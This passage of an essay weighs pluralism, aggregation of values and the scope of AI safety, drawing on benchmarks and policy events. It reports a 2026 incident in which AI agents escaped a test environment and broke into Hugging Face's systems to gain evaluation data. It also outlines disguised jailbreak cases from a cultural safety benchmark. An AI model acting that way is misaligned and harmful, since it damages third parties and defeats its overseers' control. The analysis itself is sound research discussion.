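Ordinary chatbots already present more than one view sometimes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that Overton pluralism fits current training methods, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

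*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' answers represent people with differing views. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and asked each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. They counted a group's view as covered by an answer if the group's members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their view.

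On gun control, for example, participants held six distinct views. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If one was the view that laws should be stricter, held by about 61% of participants, and the other was a mixed position held by about 5%, the answer would score about 0.66 on a second measure that weights views by popularity.

Across all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure, where 1 is perfect. Covering one view per question would have scored 0.169. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.687. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on every question, so they sometimes failed to represent even that group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may contain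 more disagreement about what represents them, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

These scores measure whether people feel represented, and some people may not feel represented by any answer that gives space to their opponents. The study doesn't show how well a skilled human writer would do. Its eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and all its participants lived in the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that both met their criteria and tested coverage of the range of views by country or group.

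A bland answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven of the models' coverage of different views with earlier ratings of their political slant. The models that covered more views tended to be rated slightly more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat neutrality as a substitute for pluralism.

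*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) includes a human benchmark, though for creative work rather than opinions. The study measured how much of one sample of human responses had a close match in a second human sample of the same size, and how much had a close match in a model's responses. The human samples matched about 89%. Five fairly small open models averaged 35% for unusual uses of everyday objects, 39% for lists of unrelated words, and 47% for Harry Potter fan fiction. Making the models' word choices more random raised the averages to between 50% and 55%, but also produced more output unlike anything the people had written. The responses the models missed were mostly ones that were also unusual among people.

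Language models cover individual points more easily than whole outlooks. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared model-written book reviews with human ones. GPT-4.1 covered at most 62.7% of the topics people raised, and all the models did considerably worse at covering the combinations of opinions that made up a reader's perspective. Similarly, a chatbot might list cost, distance and family without describing how they fit together for a woman who wants to give birth in her mother's village.

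Models also tend to omit disagreement about facts. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 claims that Wikidata, the open database behind much of Wikipedia, records as disputed. None acknowledged the disputes reliably, and letting them reason at length before answering made them worse at this overall.

### Losing before anyone votes

Preference training can lose a minority's preferences before raters choose between replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that mentions the support of their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers raters four secular replies, nobody can choose a religious one, and the training data will not show that anyone wanted it.

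Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested how common this is. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had picked three of the answers to differ in the values they expressed, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. They scored people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

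People in every country varied widely, with most near the middle. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers fell at the secular and self-expressive end, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis excluded every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are. The models were less one-sided in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned towards tradition and security in Hindi.

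When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional answer. Asking for four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and raised the share of sets with an answer that emphasised security from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets expressed a chosen value more strongly than the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on ordinary sets gave results close to chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models.

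An AI judge made the choices in that experiment and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such values from varied answers, but it doesn't show that users are happier with the outcome. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend releasing a model trained towards only one of these values. They used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, so researchers can see how people disagree about those answers.

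Other work changes how models are trained. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used one model to merge the outputs of others trained for different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives directly. That would be cheaper for a ministry to run, but the model can learn to present the midwives' view only if someone has included that view in the training data.

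### When majorities go round in a circle

A vote on how the chatbot should behave may have no stable winner, even though voting seems fair. Suppose three equally large groups each rank three rules for answering women with healthy pregnancies. Under *Clinic*, the chatbot recommends the clinic. Under *Home*, it recommends a home birth with a midwife. Under *Both*, it describes both options and leaves the choice to the woman.

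| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Clinic | Both | Home |
| Young mothers | Both | Home | Clinic |
| Midwives | Home | Clinic | Both |

The midwives prefer *Clinic* to *Both* because they think a frightened woman needs a clear answer. Nurses and midwives prefer *Clinic* to *Both*, nurses and young mothers prefer *Both* to *Home*, and young mothers and midwives prefer *Home* to *Clinic*. So whichever rule the ministry adopts, two-thirds of the people want to replace it with another.

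An official who controls the order of votes can then choose the result. If people vote first between *Clinic* and *Both*, *Clinic* wins and then loses to *Home*. If they vote first between *Both* and *Home*, *Both* wins and then loses to *Clinic*. Preference training hides this problem because a reward model gives each answer a single score, and three scores can't form a cycle in which each is higher than the next. With groups of equal size, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and the chatbot's behaviour then depends on its earlier training.

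In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result about such problems. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people start with.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
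- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

This rules out a perfect formula for turning everyone's rankings into one set of rules for the chatbot. But not every disagreement leads to a circle. If the midwives ranked *Both* above *Clinic*, *Both* would beat each of the other rules. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if each woman can choose her own version of the chatbot, because the district then doesn't need a single ranking. But people would still have to agree on which versions to offer and what every version must do in an emergency.

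The theorem also covers only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the contractor asks 100 women to rate answers A and B from the earlier example, along with a compromise, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by 60 women | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Rating by 40 women | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Average rating | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 1 | 5 |

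A developer who maximises the average picks A, while one who protects whoever is worst off picks the compromise. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas ranging from one policy to the other. Someone has to choose the formula, and that choice is a value judgement about how much a majority's gain can excuse a minority's loss. The formulas also work only if a given rating means the same thing to everyone, but one woman's 5 may be another's 8.

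### Which perspectives may a system refuse?

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Popularity isn't enough, because if many people in the district believed that heavy bleeding after a birth was cleansing and needed no treatment, that belief could count as reasonable, and acting on it could kill someone. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions, for example for safety, which would have to exclude this belief, but they leave open who should write them.

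Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. That way, nobody simply imposes their views on everyone else. He doesn't think a system could learn those principles just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. Someone would also have to choose whose behaviour to study, and Gabriel asks whether to leave out people who are "manifestly unethical (sociopathic) or unreasonable (fundamentalists)". People looking for shared principles therefore start by disagreeing about whose views to include.

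The philosopher John Rawls proposed a test that may help here, which is to consider what rules people would choose if they didn't know what position they would occupy in society. Someone who might turn out to be the pregnant woman, her husband, a midwife or a nurse would almost certainly want warnings about dangerous symptoms to reach the woman herself. People choosing this way might still disagree about how firmly the chatbot should recommend the clinic. The test therefore supports a few strict limits but leaves most of the chatbot's manner open.

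Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Their group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A system that promotes the good life could easily promote its makers' idea of it, so they require the system's own values to leave room for liberty and pluralism. Users and communities must keep the power to decide what the system aims at. A woman who asks the chatbot to hold her to her plan to rest more has consented to its guidance. If the ministry sets it to nag every woman about rest, that is what the paper calls "technocratic imposition".

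The condition excludes a chatbot that promotes one way of life and hides the alternatives. The condition helps less when a user and her community want different things, which raises the problem of oppression within cultures again. If the village wants a chatbot that never mentions the clinic and one woman wants to hear about it, liberty is a reason to tell her. The village elders could reasonably reply that a rule that puts individuals first is not neutral between their way of life and the capital's.

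The 6-Pack of Care, by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's needs and relationships. It relies less on principles that everyone must accept in advance. Accelerating AI Ethics' podcast episode *6-Pack of Care* lists its six parts as attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Tang and Green want many small AI systems instead of one that governs everyone. The Living Library's *Civic AI* quotes their proposal that a community should be able to own, inspect, correct and switch off its system.

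Local control makes mistakes easier to correct. If the chatbot kept insulting the midwives, the district could change it without waiting for the ministry. It also reduces the need for one answer to every moral disagreement, because the next valley can run its system differently. But someone has to decide whether the chatbot stays on, and that may not be the person who needs it most. To be attentive and responsive, the people in charge would have to listen to a woman whom the elders had overruled. If they didn't, she would need a right that the elders couldn't vote away, and local ownership doesn't provide one.

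### Pluralism is not relativism

A critic could say that each of these limits is another contested value. Fairness, liberty and care all have opponents, and so does the idea that a woman's survival matters more than her family's honour. On this view, pluralists who refuse to serve those opponents are doing what they accuse AI companies of doing.

The limits aren't neutral, as the critic says, but pluralism doesn't require neutrality. A relativist thinks no outlook is better than any other except by the standards of a particular person or culture. A pluralist such as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thinks there are many genuine values, that they can conflict, and that some outlooks are still wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise say that rejecting paternalism doesn't commit them to "naïve moral relativism". Relativism wouldn't help the critic much, since a relativist has no general grounds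 for objecting when a company imposes its values on a village.

Almost any limit will have opponents, so opposition alone doesn't show that a limit is unjustified. A limit should be judged by the reasons for it. The case for always warning a woman about dangerous bleeding rests on medical evidence and on her interest in staying alive, which nearly everyone accepts. The case for refusing to help her husband keep her from the clinic is that helping would let him impose his perspective on decisions about her body. It is much harder to justify rejecting a view merely because officials in the capital find it backward.

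A refusal can also be partial. The chatbot could explain to a new mother that some families think a woman should not leave the house for forty days after a birth, since she may need to understand her mother-in-law. It could help her follow the custom safely if she wanted to, but it shouldn't tell her to stay indoors if she had a fever and needed a doctor. Developers can therefore set strict limits on what a system recommends or helps people do, and much looser limits on what it describes.

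Good reasons for a limit still don't give anyone the authority to impose it. The ministry can claim authority over medical warnings because it has the expertise and voters can hold it accountable for deaths. It has a much weaker claim to decide how a chatbot should talk about mothers-in-law, and the contractor has almost none. A company can consult the public about its rules, but consultation before release won't help a woman who later finds that the chatbot refuses to discuss something she needs to know. She would need to be able to complain to someone with the power to change the rule.

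## Why do technical safety researchers object?

People who oppose a wide definition of AI safety doubt that those trying to stop AI systems from causing disasters should also take on problems such as chatbots insulting midwives. Hardly any of them think chatbots should do this. Technical researchers disagree about whether the field should be wider. Some helped write the research agenda of Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gave supporters of a wider field one of their arguments. The objections come from particular researchers, philosophers and journalists. On current figures, the complaint about money is weaker than it sounds, but the objections to untestable release requirements and to local exceptions from basic limits are much stronger.

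### Would catastrophic risks lose attention?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for well over a decade, wants one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes his view that it is wiser to think about different problems differently. Yudkowsky also guesses that people who work on AI bias are trying to broaden every term for work on preventing human extinction to stop that work.

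Technical safety researchers object partly because few people know how to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or would evade its own monitoring. If an institute also has to assess damage to cultures and gets no new staff, it will do less of that testing. Nobody can reverse an extinction, so the tests it skipped could matter more than everything it learned about cultural damage.

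Critics of existential-risk talk make the opposite complaint, that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants saw five headlines about existential risks, others saw five about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

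The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction from those harms. But that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. People in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

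*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that takes existential risk seriously, welcomes the finding. It notes that Hoes used the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so any bias she had was probably against the finding.

But the experiments don't answer Yudkowsky. One group read headlines about bias and lost jobs, but Hoes and Gilardi report no test of whether this made people care less about catastrophes. They also measured opinions after a single exposure and didn't study how anyone allocates money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. An institute with one vacancy can hire only one specialist, even if everyone there worries about both kinds of risk.

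In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the reasoning behind the same complaint about distraction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk. For each supposed effect of existential-risk talk, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They accept, for example, that technology executives are prominent in discussions of AI policy. But they note that academics, politicians and civil society groups take part too, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions while playing risks down. They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity, but they accept that there are some trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might spend money on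 removing biased and toxic text from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

The same questions apply to Yudkowsky's worry. It needs evidence that a wider term has taken resources from work on catastrophes, and a wider term could also bring resources in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom are campaigners, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. Such messages could help win public support for regulating AI, but the study doesn't show that people moved by a message about jobs would support spending on defences against engineered viruses.

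### Where the money goes

Broadening the definition of AI safety could raise or lower funding for work on catastrophic risks, depending on how much new money it attracts and how the total is divided. Suppose a fund spends all of its $10 million on catastrophic risks, then widens its remit, attracts new donors and grows to $15 million. Work on catastrophic risks would gain funding if it received 70% of the new total ($10.5 million), but lose funding if it received 60% ($9 million).

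Figures on philanthropy show no sign of a loss so far. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 donors and funds that support AI safety, most of them concerned mainly with catastrophic risks. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because many of the entries are estimates and some money that one fund gave to another is counted twice. The largest entry for 2026 is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to spend on catastrophic risks, some of which may be unrelated to AI.

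The best-known fund for AI's effects on society is much smaller. In 2025, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The money must cover democracy, education, work, security, and humanities and culture. Under humanities and culture, the announcement mentions protecting artists' work from theft but not protecting communities' customs. By May 2026, the coalition had made its first grants and was planning a $10 million open call, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

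The comparison leaves out governments, universities and the companies' own teams, so it can't show how much the world spends on addressing either kind of harm. It also can't show how much catastrophe funders would have raised if everyone had used "AI safety" narrowly. But funding for work on catastrophes is growing quickly while many governments and researchers already use the term broadly. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that nearly all the big funders have been in the field for a long time. A conference that broadens its call for papers is unlikely to make donors who decided years ago switch to cultural heritage.

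Funders can also protect money for catastrophic AI risk by naming that risk explicitly, however widely others define "safety". In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited people to found new AI safety organisations, and it automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, similarly told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

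The objection does hold for scarce staff and decision-makers' time. A government institute with three weeks to test a model before release can't test for everything, and a minister may read only one briefing on AI that month. In both cases someone has to rank the harms, and neither definition provides a ranking.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 made the ranking seem more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get data that would help them in an evaluation. In September, leaders of the largest AI companies warned of runaway systems and human extinction, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

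The break-in showed that AI agents can leave a test environment and attack a real company without anyone telling them to, so sceptics can no longer dismiss loss of control as science fiction. The incident provides little evidence about how likely extinction is, but a developer who can't keep a model inside a test has a strong reason to fix that before working on cultural integrity, relational autonomy or epistemic justice.

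Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate in law at Harvard, and Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia, reply in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that this way of talking sidelines harm to people's rights. They argue that people treat risk as an objective property of a model, although someone has to choose which risks to name, measure and address. Companies make many of those choices in their own safety frameworks. If the danger is thought to lie inside the model, the companies and their technical experts seem best placed to manage it, and questions about accountability and compensation get less attention.

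They use the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. News reports described a "rogue" agent and an AI out of control. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but listed several human decisions about the test's design that contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was reaching the internet.

The detail about May is Domino and Weedon's best point, and a safety engineer would agree with it. A company that sees a warning and carries on has an organisational problem that better model training won't fix. They give less support for the claim that talk of catastrophe has displaced concern for rights. They don't compare how much attention each received before and after the incidents, and the survey experiments found no consistent displacement in individual opinions. Institutions may behave differently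 from individuals, but researchers would have to measure that.

The break-in also fits poorly into a debate that sets present harms against future ones, because it was a present harm with an identifiable victim. Responding to it mainly required people who can secure a test environment, and few of them would otherwise have been doing research such as interviewing midwives. Competition is stronger for the attention of executives and officials. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries rank it first. As an example of a harm that has already happened, it cites the spread of political misinformation in Kenya before today's chatbots existed. The question is a fair one to put to a summit's organisers, but it doesn't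 show that the ranking is wrong, because people in Kenya would also die in a global catastrophe.

### Doing what someone intends

Another objection separates two problems that the word "alignment" can cover. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop preference training, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" (*Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, 2018). In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property *intent alignment*. It does not cover how much the system knows or how good its judgement is.

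Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned in Christiano's narrow sense, because it was trying to get what the user wanted. It could also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral error and still be aligned. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broader one adds problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

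One can go further and argue that intent alignment has to come first. Even if the women, midwives and nurses of the invented district agreed on a perfect set of principles for the maternal-health chatbot, their agreement would be useless unless someone knew how to make the chatbot try to follow them. A system that pursued some goal of its own would ignore the district's values as readily as the ministry's. On this view, researchers should first learn how to make a system serve anyone at all and let others argue about whom it should serve.

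The two problems are different, but developers have to face them at the same time. The contractor has to hire raters and write rules before the chatbot can answer anyone, and those choices settle whose values it serves. It also matters who H is. If H is the ministry, a perfectly aligned chatbot might put the midwives out of work because the ministry wanted to save money. If H is a husband who wants to hide the clinic's advice from his wife, alignment with him makes the chatbot more dangerous to her.

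The boundary is also less clear when H is a group. Christiano says that "what H wants" is even harder to make sense of than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. For one person, this might mean asking whether they prefer apples or oranges. But if H is a district where each rule for the chatbot loses a vote to another rule, nobody can say what H wants without first making a moral and political choice about how to combine people's wishes. Gabriel's 2020 paper makes the related argument that the technical and moral parts of alignment affect each other.

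Intent alignment would still give supporters of the three values some of what they want. Christiano's ideal assistant decides whether to ask a question by considering how much the answer matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. A chatbot that did this for a pregnant woman would ask what worried her about the clinic before it recommended a plan. But if she wanted to hand over every decision, as some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study did, the chatbot would protect her autonomy less well, because trying to do what she wanted would mean taking over.

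Christiano's distinction is a good reason for some researchers to specialise in intent alignment and for the problem to have its own name, but it doesn't justify defining AI safety as intent alignment. A translation tool that drops the name of an antibiotic may be trying to do what its user wants, but almost everyone would call the result unsafe. Christiano was defining alignment, not AI safety, and says he has no strong view about whether "alignment" should refer to his problem or to something else.

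### Are the three values too vague to test?

An engineer deciding whether to approve a release needs requirements that the system can pass or fail. *What Is AI Safety?* says that safety research assumes harms are measurable, and Fearnley and colleagues excluded systemic harms partly because testers can't see them in a model's outputs. Together, these points form a serious objection to including cultural integrity, relational autonomy and epistemic justice in AI safety, although neither paper raises it against all three.

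Suppose two evaluators study the invented district after the chatbot has been running for five years. Both find that visits to midwives have fallen by 40%. One reports damage to the culture, and the other reports that women now have a service they like better. Since they agree on every number, another survey of visits won't settle the disagreement. If the ministry had made "no damage to cultural integrity" a condition of its contract, the contractor couldn't have known what to build, and each side could have hired the evaluator whose verdict it preferred.

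Supporters of the three values can reply that AI safety researchers already study ideas that are just as vague. Christiano calls his own definition of alignment "extremely imprecise" and expects a more exact one only after significant progress. Researchers work on alignment anyway. Swoboda and colleagues find that both sides of the existential risk debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, often without defining them. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for the risk of human extinction, but Kulveit and colleagues also count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, and such a loss is no easier to measure than the decline of a midwifery tradition.

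The reply works for research, where an imprecise idea can lead to a precise one, but not for a release requirement. Companies test whether a model can help with a particular kind of weapon or cyberattack, not whether it poses "existential risk" as a whole, and they decide beforehand which results would worry them. Supporters of the three values would likewise have to replace each value with narrower claims that a tester could find false.

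Some of these values are easier to turn into testable requirements than others. A tester can change a speaker's stated identity, keep everything else the same, and see whether the chatbot gives the speaker's report less weight, so part of epistemic justice could become a requirement fairly soon. Damage to a culture may take a generation to appear, and whether a change counts as damage depends on what the community wanted, so it is a poor condition for a release next month. The objection is compatible with research on all three values and with release requirements based on parts of them, but not with a contract or law that simply tells developers to respect them.

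### The loss of cross-party support

In March 2024 Albergotti reported that a person at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that a wider meaning of "safety" would combine political subjects, such as content moderation, with subjects that had not been political, such as bioweapons. AI safety might then become another name for what conservatives called "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men, and advocates feared that such episodes would discredit the whole safety movement. Albergotti concluded that the people who guard against nuclear disaster shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of generated images, because the dispute over images would make them less likely to succeed.

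Alondra Nelson disagreed. She told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safety broadly, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow its meaning. She also denied that social harms were a partisan issue, saying that people in both American parties worried about young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

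Later events partly confirmed the warning. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The following month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

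Security kept its political appeal, even to an administration that had campaigned against "woke AI." Domino and Weedon recount that in June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 model. Officials feared that users could bypass the model's guardrails and use it for cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. The administration was willing to restrict an American company's product over a danger that fits the narrow definition of safety. But it gave no clear process or standard of evidence and later lifted the restrictions, so political support for a narrow definition doesn't guarantee that officials will apply it well.

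These events don't show that the wide definition caused the backlash. Trump's administration also opposed much AI regulation on economic grounds, and would probably have revoked Biden's order even if it had dealt only with bioweapons. SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, failed despite its narrow purpose. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, citing the burden on the state's AI companies and the danger to innovation, but signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes.

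The order against "woke AI" also shows that politicians will fight over the values in chatbots whether or not anyone calls them a safety issue. The three values needn't belong to the left. Religious conservatives might welcome a test that detects when chatbots give grieving people only secular advice, and many would sympathise with a village that wanted to keep its own customs. Supporters make cultural integrity easier to attack when they present it only in the language of diversity programmes.

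Albergotti's argument is strongest when it concerns institutions. If a single office tests models for help with bioweapons and also judges how they portray ethnic groups, a scandal over the second job can lose it the funding for both. A government can avoid this by giving the jobs to different offices, even if it regards both as AI safety. That would go against Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice to bring such teams together, at least in government. The two offices would also find it harder to notice a fault that concerns them both, such as a guardrail that fails in one language.

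### Limits that should hold everywhere

Developers who defer to local norms may weaken protections that everyone should have. Okin makes the moral part of this objection in her essay on multiculturalism, though she is writing about governments rather than AI. A woman could die if the district's elders had the chatbot send its warnings about bleeding only to husbands.

Another problem is technical, because a chatbot usually can't check who is typing. Suppose healers in the district use tiny doses of a poisonous plant, so the contractor lets the chatbot explain how to prepare it to anyone who claims to be a healer there. Anyone who wants to poison someone can then make the same claim. An exception that depends on an unverified identity applies in practice to everybody, so the limit becomes as weak as its most permissive local version.

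The best reply is that respect for a culture rarely requires such exceptions. The midwives want the chatbot to take their reports seriously, the contractor to ask before copying their songs, and the ministry to consult them. None of these requests would weaken a limit on dangerous advice. Pluralists such as Sorensen and colleagues also allow for restrictions on what a system will do. Local people can even strengthen a general limit, for example by telling developers which words are used as caste insults.

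A limit that applies everywhere can be dangerous if the people who set it know too little about local conditions. The guardrail that discards the midwife's message about heavy bleeding is an example. Childbirth in the district would be safer if people there could change that guardrail.

A developer might try to get the benefits without the risk by letting communities make limits stricter but never looser. But a rule against discussing contraception with unmarried women would be stricter and still leave those women worse off. It is more useful to ask who bears the risk of a change and whether that person has agreed to it. A woman may ask the chatbot to stop reminding her about her diet, because she bears most of the risk, but her husband and the elders can't ask it to stop warning her about bleeding.

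The objection is therefore sound against any proposal that lets a community's spokesmen remove a protection from someone else, and against exceptions that anyone can claim by typing a sentence. It is no reason to reject consulting the district or giving midwives fair credit for what they know. Many cases fall between these. Because of a limit meant for strangers, a healer who really needs to know about the poisonous plant would have to get the information elsewhere, for instance from a clinic that can check who she is.

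## Can evaluations measure these harms?

Researchers can now measure how often a chatbot overlooks a taboo or helps with a crime specific to one country. They have far fewer ways to measure whether chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives or their standing as knowers, and the slow loss of a tradition is even harder to detect. Even in the better tests, a model's score can still change with the form of the question, and testers mostly treat each country as a single culture.

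### What a valid test needs

To find out whether the maternal-health chatbot disregards midwives, the ministry would first have to define the harm narrowly enough for a tester to recognise it, for example as advice that ignores a midwife's report of a dangerous symptom. People who know the district should write the test cases, because a programmer in the capital won't know how a midwife in the district describes heavy bleeding. The testers should set a scoring rule before they see any answers.

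Several judges should then score the same answers separately. If they often disagree, the definition may be too vague, or the judges may hold different values. Some agreement happens by luck, and researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If two judges agree on 83% of answers but would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.66. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

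Finally, someone has to show that the scores are connected with harm outside the test. The ministry would want to know, for instance, whether midwives stop reporting symptoms to chatbots that score badly. This is the hardest requirement to meet, and none of the benchmarks below comes with evidence of such a connection.

### Attacks and taboos in ten countries

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,500 test cases, with 450 attacks and 100 cultural scenarios for each of ten countries. It covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, using one language per country.

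The attacks are harmful requests in disguise. Half of the 50 types of harm are the same everywhere, and the other half are specific to the country. In one Korean case, the user wants to cheat tenants under *jeonse*, a system of large lump-sum housing deposits, and disguises the request as an email from a professor who needs historical data on property fraud. A tester who only translated American prompts would miss this case.

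In the cultural scenarios, a user who isn't trying to trick the model asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions in passing a plan that would offend people or break a local law. For example, a Turkish user plans to throw away bread, which people in Turkey consider disrespectful. The model passes if it points out the problem.

Language models with web search proposed the harms and taboos and wrote the cases. Two native speakers per country then rejected the invalid ones and ranked the rest. Local people therefore mostly selected cases rather than writing them, and a taboo that the models never proposed had little chance of being included.

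Choi and colleagues report three rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that get an unsafe answer, including partial help. The *neutral-safe rate* is the share of attacks that get an irrelevant or incoherent reply. The *cultural sensitivity rate* is the share of replies to cultural scenarios that identify the problem, counting only replies that engage with the task. If a model faced 100 attacks, helped with 20, properly refused 50 and gave irrelevant or incoherent replies to 30, its attack success rate would be 20% and its neutral-safe rate 30%. If it gave relevant replies to 80 of 100 cultural scenarios, and 40 of those replies identified the problem, its cultural sensitivity rate would be 50%.

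These are the averages for the ten leading general-purpose models that they tested:

| Model | Attack success rate (lower is better) | Cultural sensitivity rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 63.6% |
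| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 42.8% |
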